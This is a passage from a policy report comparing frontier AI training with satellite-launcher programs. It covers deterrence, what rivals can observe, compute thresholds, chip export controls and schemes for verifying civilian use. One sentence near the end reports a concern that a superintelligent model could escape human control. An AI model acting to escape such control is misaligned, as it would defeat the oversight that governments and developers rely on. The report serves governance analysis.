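A better-known work, *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from nuclear deterrence. It argues that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Capable states would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

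If they are right, a project's declared purpose hardly matters. A company that built superintelligence, meaning AI better than humans in nearly every field, would alarm other states even if it cared only about its customers. Similarly, the UN resolutions on North Korea covered satellite launches by banning the technology whatever its use. But the proposal needs a way to tell threatening projects from ordinary ones. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes the proposal's aim of sparing data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", and doubts that Washington or Beijing could make that distinction accurately and in time.

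Most writers on the subject also turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it, and government officials regularly make the same comparison, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Satellite launchers are a closer match than nuclear weapons in one respect, because launchers and AI models both have customers. The point-by-point comparison below is new to this report.

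### What do governments and companies say the training is for?

The US government does not describe frontier AI as purely civilian. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, promises that winning the AI race will bring human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also recommends that the Defense Department arrange priority access to companies' computing power during a national emergency.

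China's main policy document that year was more civilian in tone. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 cover research, industry, consumption, public services and government, and set a target of more than 70 per cent uptake of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. A 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and called for closer integration of military and civilian work. Chinese laboratories describe their ambitions in terms of that national goal, according to AI Frontiers, while the major American ones openly say they want to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most valuable work.

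OpenAI has been unusually frank about the strategic side of AI. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the company, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) say they want to achieve AI's potential for good and reduce the chance of war. They also argue that a country with a lead in AI would want to keep it even without a military motive, because AI has so many other uses. They estimate that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds nearly every country's military research budget. From this they infer that governments will gain a tool for speeding up science, some of it military, from an effort about as large as their own defence research.

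In these statements, Washington and Beijing both say that AI matters for power, so their rivals have to work out how much each purpose counts, and whether the state would train models on this scale without the military one. North Korea posed a different problem in 1998 and 2009, when rivals had to judge whether it was lying about the purpose of its launches.

Public statements about AI also tend to overstate its capabilities, whereas North Korea and Iran played down the military value of their launchers. AI companies have strong reasons to play up what AGI could do because large claims attract investors. Karl Mueller makes this point in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and advises a country that leads the race to avoid overselling AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Mueller admits that the US government has little influence over these claims compared with the companies. A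 Chinese analyst who reads an American company's plans could therefore overestimate the threat even if no one in Washington intended one.

### The comparison point by point

| | Satellite launcher | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | Booster: engines, tanks, staging | Trained model, chips and data centre |
| Steps left before military use | Re-entry vehicle, more accurate guidance, flight tests as a missile | Analysis, hacking or research: access, perhaps fine-tuning. Weapons: fitting the model to hardware, then testing |
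| Time those steps take | Usually years | Possibly hours or days for software; much longer for weapons |
| What a rival can see | Launches, trajectories, test stands, large factories | Buildings, power supply and some chip purchases, but seldom what the model is doing |
| Does the civilian program make economic sense? | Rarely | It has a very large market, though training may still cost more than it earns |
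| Who runs it | Usually a state agency or the armed forces | Mostly private companies, with varying ties to the state |
| Making more | Each missile needs its own engines and airframe | Copying the weights costs almost nothing, but running many copies takes many chips |

### What is left to do after training?

A state that has a satellite launcher and wants an ICBM still has to flight-test the rocket as a missile, and foreign radars can track those flights. The tests come after the leaders have decided to build a weapon, so they reveal that decision as well as the hardware. With AI, the most visible event is training, which happens before anyone has to choose a military use and looks much the same whether or not the model is later used that way.

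How much work it takes to adapt a civilian model for military use depends on the use. People already analyse intelligence, look for weaknesses in computer networks and do weapons research on computers. An official with access to a commercial model can start using it for these tasks at once, and outsiders would not see a test.

Putting a model into a weapon takes longer. According to Hickey, it requires research for the particular military task, combining the model with military hardware, testing it in military conditions and making it work with existing defence systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Armed forces that change slowly could have excellent models for years and get little from them. Some of the integration work, such as trials of new drones, would also be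 visible.

Vaynman and Volpe think AI could let a military convert civilian systems "in hours rather than months" by retraining models for new tasks. Their example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which armies quickly turned commercially available drones into weapons. That shows how fast soldiers can adapt cheap hardware, but it did not involve retraining a frontier model. The estimate is believable for software but probably far too short for a missile's targeting system.

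Even where the last steps are slow, rivals may be unable to observe the early ones. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that the following decade brings a century's worth of progress. This would endanger missile submarines, which are safe only because they are hard to find. A navy would still need to build the sensors and put them in the sea, and its rivals might notice. But they would have far less time to respond than if they had seen the science develop.

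This difference affects how much warning a rival gets. In 1995, US analysts expected at least five years between an ICBM's first flight and its deployment. Daley points out that a rival who discovers a forbidden AI training run after someone has trained and copied the model gets information but no warning. The nearest rocket equivalent would be a satellite launch that left behind a finished missile and the means to copy it.

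### What can a rival see?

A frontier data centre is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and its chips come through a concentrated supply chain. But Daley notes that the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A satellite photograph can show the building's size but not who uses the chips or what for.

Analysts have better physical evidence for judging rockets than for judging AI training. Outsiders' estimates of the Unha-3's range differed by thousands of kilometres, but physics limited how wrong they could be. There is no equivalent equation for calculating military capability from a number of chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less and needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models. Its developers attributed this partly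 to better algorithms, so an analyst who had counted only DeepSeek's chips would have underestimated the company. AI Frontiers cites reports that the release surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

A finished model's ability also varies with how it is used. Pruet and colleagues note that a model can do some tasks only when it uses more computing power to reason for longer. Similarly, a missile can fly farther with a lighter warhead. In both cases, an ordinary demonstration can understate what the owner could do in an emergency.

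A state could also mistake a civilian project for a threat. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. American officials might then start planning sabotage. The error resembles Japan's misjudgement of the Taepodong-1 launch in 1998. A mistake about a rocket could lead to sanctions or a diplomatic crisis, but if states followed *Superintelligence Strategy*, a mistake about a data centre could lead to an attack on it.

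Critics of the strategy focus on this weakness. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the strategy's red lines for AI development are unclear and that states could not monitor them. Sarah Kreps, in the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions.

AI training has no close equivalent to a rocket's trajectory, which was the best evidence of a single launch's purpose. Vaynman and Volpe wrote in 2023 that any signs of a military system's purpose would probably lie deep in its code, where a rival could find them only with access to the system. Few governments would allow that access, because it would also reveal commercial and military secrets.

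Secrecy is also weaker evidence with AI than it was with rockets, because AI companies routinely hide their methods from competitors. A senior official at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested to Pruet and colleagues that a developer might become secretive to bring fusion power to the grid first and so dominate the world economy.

Rivals may still learn enough by other means. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may often trust their intelligence services to identify the important military facilities, and so not need to check civilian computing. But it acknowledges that some high-risk military uses may not depend on easily detected facilities. Spies inside an organisation could learn who has access to a model, which would be better evidence of its purpose than more photographs of the building.

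### Why a real market proves so little

Chow's economic test for a rocket was whether commerce could explain it. North Korea's satellite launcher had no commercial customers. AI had reached roughly one person in ten by February 2026, according to Pruet and colleagues, and now has more than a billion users. Frontier training therefore does much better on this test than most launchers, which a reader might take as good evidence that its purpose is civilian.

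A large commercial AI industry is good evidence of a civilian purpose, but it is little help in judging whether there is a military one as well. A state that wanted AI only for its economy would welcome such an industry, but so would one that wanted military advantage, because customers help pay for the chips and the models.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a state wants frontier AI mainly for strategic advantage. Suppose also that 95 per cent of states with that aim have a large commercial AI industry, as do 90 per cent of states without it. Seeing such an industry should raise the rival's estimate only to 41 per cent. The rival then discovers a huge training cluster that the government pays for and no company uses. If half the states with the strategic aim would build one, but only 5 per cent of the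 others would, the estimate should rise to about 87 per cent.

The economic test is still useful for the part of a program that customers and investors would not pay for. Private investors supply most of the money in the United States, so if the government paid for much more training than they would support, the extra spending would need another explanation. That could be military advantage, but it could also be prestige. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Barnhart that uses the American–Soviet space race to suggest that prestige may also drive competition in AI. A purely commercial program could also look suspiciously unprofitable if a company misjudged the market and overspent.

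Private ownership is weak evidence for a similar reason, as the rocket firm OTRAG's time in Libya suggested. American AI companies are much more independent of their government than North Korea's space agency is of its own, but some have military contracts. AI Frontiers says leading Chinese firms have close ties to their government and that it can require their help at any time. In both countries, a company may have entirely commercial aims while the state has other aims.

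### Disguise, spillover or hedging?

The comparison holds best for technical spillover. Pruet and colleagues observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming, writing and other tasks at the same time. If that continues, a company that trains a better model for programmers will usually also produce a better one for intelligence analysts, even unintentionally. Developing a space launch vehicle leaves clear gaps in missile technology, such as heat shields. With civilian AI, the remaining gaps are in military data, hardware and organisation, and they are small for some uses.

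Frontier AI technology passes mainly from civilian to military use, because companies train the leading models. In most countries, rocket technology went mainly the other way, from missiles to launchers. India is the nearest rocket precedent for AI, because its space program supplied a motor for the Agni missile, but nine years passed between the SLV-3's first successful launch and the Agni's first flight.

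Hedging also fits, though it works differently. A government that hedges with a rocket has to maintain a program it might not otherwise want, whereas one with a large AI industry gets the option of military use with little extra effort, and its leaders need not order anything a rival could detect. The clearest signs of hedging would be arrangements for using the industry in a crisis. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to take over computing power for national purposes and the moment that power is available. The American plan for priority access is meant to shorten that time. The plan may be simple prudence, but *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that hedging one side considers reasonable can look like aggression to another.

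Disguise is the weakest part of the comparison for now, because governments have little reason to hide military AI behind civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe think they could do so easily, which is probably right. North Korea risked new sanctions if it tested an ICBM openly in 2022, but no treaty forbids a military from training a large model, so a false civilian label would mainly help a state avoid alarming its rivals. A ban on military AI training would give governments a much stronger reason to lie.

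### Does the comparison import suspicion?

The best-known satellite launchers in this history belonged to North Korea and Iran, heavily sanctioned states that their rivals already distrusted. Comparing AI companies with them could make ordinary commercial work look sinister before anyone has examined it. Even the word "cover" suggests that someone is hiding something. Hatz reports a related complaint from critics of nuclear analogies, that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. For the same reason, scholars in Hatz's review mostly agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race.

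This is a serious problem if people use the comparison to decide whether a state is guilty, but much less serious if they use it to decide what evidence to look for. Hatz replies to the critics that differences between two fields can be informative, since it is useful to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The same goes for rockets. AI has no equivalent of flight-testing a rocket as a missile, which is one of the most important facts about AI and is easy to overlook without the comparison.

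The rocket cases also give reasons to be less suspicious. North Korea's 1998 launch was a real attempt to reach orbit, and Japan never turned its large solid-fuel launchers into missiles. An analyst who knew only about the disguised tests of 2022 would expect deception far too often.

Either China or the United States could take North Korea's place in the comparison. American companies train leading models, the US government speaks openly of winning a race, and its plan would give the military first claim on those companies' computing power in an emergency. A Chinese analyst could use the table above to make a case against the United States at least as easily as an American could make one against China. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can nearly always find words or actions that fit what they already suspect. Officials in either capital could test their judgement by asking whether they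 would accept the same evidence about their own companies as proof of hostile intent.

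## Could the rules tried on rockets work for AI training?

If officials cannot tell from outside what a rival's AI training is for, they could write rules that do not depend on its purpose. The MTCR did this for rockets by basing its export limit on payload and range. The nearest AI equivalent is the compute threshold, a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

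### Compute thresholds

Regulators measure AI training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

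The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the total. For a large dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter when the model processes a token, plus about four more operations to work out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold. But the European Commission allows an error of 30 per cent, so the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁵, just over it.

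A developer can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes it achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days.

Proposed agreements go further than the EU's rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft pact, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025 and took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime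 for Compute Governance* (2025) cites 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling, above which training would face closer scrutiny.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect | Status | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, lower limit | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | Proposal | 34 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, upper limit | 10²⁴ | Ban | Proposal | 2.3 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice, risk assessment, incident reports | In force | 23 days |
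| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked | Nearly 8 months |

### Why a compute threshold wears down faster

The MTCR's limit is based on what a rocket can do. A lighter structure or a better engine lets engineers build a smaller rocket, but it is still controlled if it can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The limit becomes less effective mainly when a state learns to make lighter warheads, which takes years. Chemistry also limits progress in rockets, because the exhaust speed of the best propellants in use is only about twice that of a Scud's.

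A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, so a developer with a better algorithm can reach the same ability while staying below the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the computation needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months. If that rate continued, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²³ three years later.

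Other estimates differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the halving time at two months, based on the models that reached a given level of ability with the least computing power, though the figure depends partly on subjective weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale and could be as low as 20-fold over a decade for very small models, compared with Ho's 22,000-fold. It also attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the move to the transformer design that current language models use. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then suddenly fail.

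Developers can also get around a threshold without a new algorithm. They can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a method called distillation, and under the Commission's guidelines they need not count the computation that trained the large model. They can also give a model more computation when it runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could cut the training needed for some abilities from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴, and notes that neither the EU threshold nor the former American one includes computation used to run a model.

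More models are crossing the EU threshold because developers keep using more compute. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. Raising it would spare ordinary developers but also exempt models more capable than those that worried legislators in 2023.

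A test of what a model can do would match the MTCR's limit more closely, but developers learn much about a model's abilities only after training it. Regulators can apply a compute threshold before training starts, which is a good reason to keep one as a first filter even if they have to revise it often.

### Controls on AI chips

The MTCR also restricts engines and other parts, and the closest AI equivalent is the export control on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has eased some of the restrictions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses these exports, moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers must meet conditions including independent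 testing in the United States and checks on customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting one in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already supply such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

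"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, which would take about ten months to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The limit affects serious AI developers but not small customers.

The test is where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, regardless of the customer's purpose. Renting 1,000 H100s in a data centre to a Chinese hospital group triggers the same requirement as renting them to a Chinese weapons designer. BIS (2026) says it wants to promote American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", but the test does not identify them. The rule resembles the UN resolutions against North Korea, which named a country and applied regardless of what its launches were for.

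Chip controls have some of the weaknesses that rocket controls had. They cover only what the supplier makes, and they give the buyer a reason to make its own, as India did when it was refused rocket parts. The November rule deleted a US control, never enforced, on exports of model weights. That leaves an odd gap, as if the MTCR had covered rocket engines but not finished rockets.

Restrictions also burden legitimate customers and suppliers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, which drew complaints that the requirement would hurt business. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule.

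### Verifying that a model is for civilian use

A state could instead promise to train frontier models only for civilian purposes. UN resolution 2231 similarly depended on what Iran's missiles were "designed" to carry, and governments never agreed on the answer. To avoid a similar dispute, negotiators would have to define "civilian" in terms an inspector can measure.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest limits on training data, such as a ban on weapons data in frontier models. Such limits would catch a large model built specifically for the military, but not a general model that an intelligence agency later uses to read intercepted messages. Baker and colleagues concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and the methods they examine cover only work that occupies thousands of chips for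 months.

Even with a measurable rule, verifiers would have to establish that the developer produced its declared models the way it says it did, that those models pass the agreed tests, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden.

The first and third could work roughly like this. The developer hands over its code, its data and saved copies of the partly trained model. Verifiers pick stretches of the training at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that the results match the developer's. Sensors in the data centre measure power use, and verifiers use the readings to estimate how much computation the chips did. If the total exceeds what the developer declared, someone may have used the difference for a secret training run.

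Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to collect the evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but needs research; the strongest versions need new hardware |
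| Sensors | Power and other readings show how much work the chips did | Could fit existing chips, but needs research and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Nearly ready; effect unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Nearly ready; depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications | Already in use; other states cannot easily check the findings |

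The methods that are ready depend on people, so they are weakest in a state that can frighten its engineers into silence. The technical methods would probably remain open to cheating until researchers solve the problems listed.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), a group led from Oxford, reached a similar view in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that algorithms improve rapidly and training is spread over many sites. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected five years of work to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". States could therefore learn to check training long before they could check the military use that worries them.

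As of April 2026, there was still no independent technical way to confirm the training computation that developers report under existing regulations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that finding hidden data centres becomes impractical before the other verification tasks do, as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could break the ban in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in just over two days.

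Better algorithms would make such a site even smaller. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10,000 H100s almost eight months. 1,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after about 28 months of algorithmic progress at Ho's rate, or about seven months at MIRI's. A site that size would use around one megawatt, well below what satellites can reliably detect.

For this reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, the memory they use and the machinery that produces them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. Its survey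 of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to reach their 10²⁴ limit, so the threshold leaves some margin for better algorithms, but enforcing it would mean inspecting a very large number of sites.

Nuclear inspectors check that civilian technology is not put to military use, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their tools could work for AI. The tools fit AI poorly in one respect, because diverted plutonium is missing from the civilian store, while a state that copies a model's weights for its army still has the original to show an inspector. Counting computation can reveal a secret training run, but it does not reveal a copied model until the army runs it on monitored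 chips.

### Notice, outside testing and borrowed models

The Hague Code asks governments to announce rocket launches in advance. The EU similarly requires AI developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or of knowing that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that this duty can apply while a company is still planning the training, because it has to reserve the chips beforehand. The notice could therefore come months before the model exists.

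But the AI Act's notice goes to a regulator that has to protect trade secrets, so rival governments may learn nothing from it. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments could exchange their own notices, including ones for military projects, which might prevent a panic over an unexplained data centre. But a training notice, like a launch notice, would reveal little about how the state will use the result.

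*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models, information security and company management above a compute threshold, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes. Outside evaluators could learn more than the foreigners who visited North Korea's launch site in April 2012, who could only look at the rocket, because an evaluator can run the model and measure its abilities. But civilian and military abilities overlap so much that a test can show that a model is dangerous without showing whom it is meant to be used against.

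A state could also use another country's AI model instead of building its own. Kim Jong Il was said to be willing to make a similar trade, giving up his rockets if other countries launched his satellites. Harack and colleagues say states could already verify agreements to transfer chips and other AI resources, provided the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that countries might get the newest chips only if they join a common system of regulation.

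The bargain works differently for AI because access to a model gives the customer much of the dangerous ability itself, whereas a foreign launch puts a customer's satellite in orbit without teaching the customer to build rockets. The AI supplier can still monitor how the customer uses the model and cut off access, so no army would want to depend on a rival's servers. The offer suits states that want AI for their economies but cannot afford to train it, and Washington and Beijing worry more about other states.

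### Should the rules ignore purpose?

The rocket cases seem to favour rules that ignore purpose. The Leap Day deal collapsed over what counted as a missile launch, an argument that the wording of resolution 1874 had already ruled out. Purpose is even harder to observe in a data centre, so the same approach is tempting for AI.

But such rules also hurt real civilian work, as happened in the dispute over India's hydrogen engines. A similar mistake with a general-purpose technology like AI would affect many more people. Scher and colleagues accept that their ban would mean giving up some benefits of AI and imposing costs on companies. The UN ban also didn't stop North Korea or give it much reason to prefer satellites to missiles.

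These objections apply much more to bans than to thresholds that trigger notice and testing. An honest company loses little by reporting a large training run and letting outsiders test the model, but a great deal if it cannot train the model or rent the chips. North Korea's example also suggests that a country that accepts inspection should get something in return. Baker and colleagues argue that if verifiers could check how buyers use exported chips, the United States could replace some of its sweeping bans and let harmless customers buy. That is probably the best use of the rocket experience, but it depends on technology that is not ready, and on China still wanting American chips when the technology is ready.

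How much purpose matters also depends on what people fear. Scher and colleagues worry mainly that a superintelligent model could escape human control. That could happen whether a hospital or an army had ordered the model, so a rule that ignores purpose addresses their concern directly. A government that fears a rival's military use of AI is closer to the MTCR's founders, since a rocket is a threat only when it carries a warhead. For that government, a compute threshold is only a proxy for the danger, because it would cover a large model used only for customer service and miss a small one that guides missiles.
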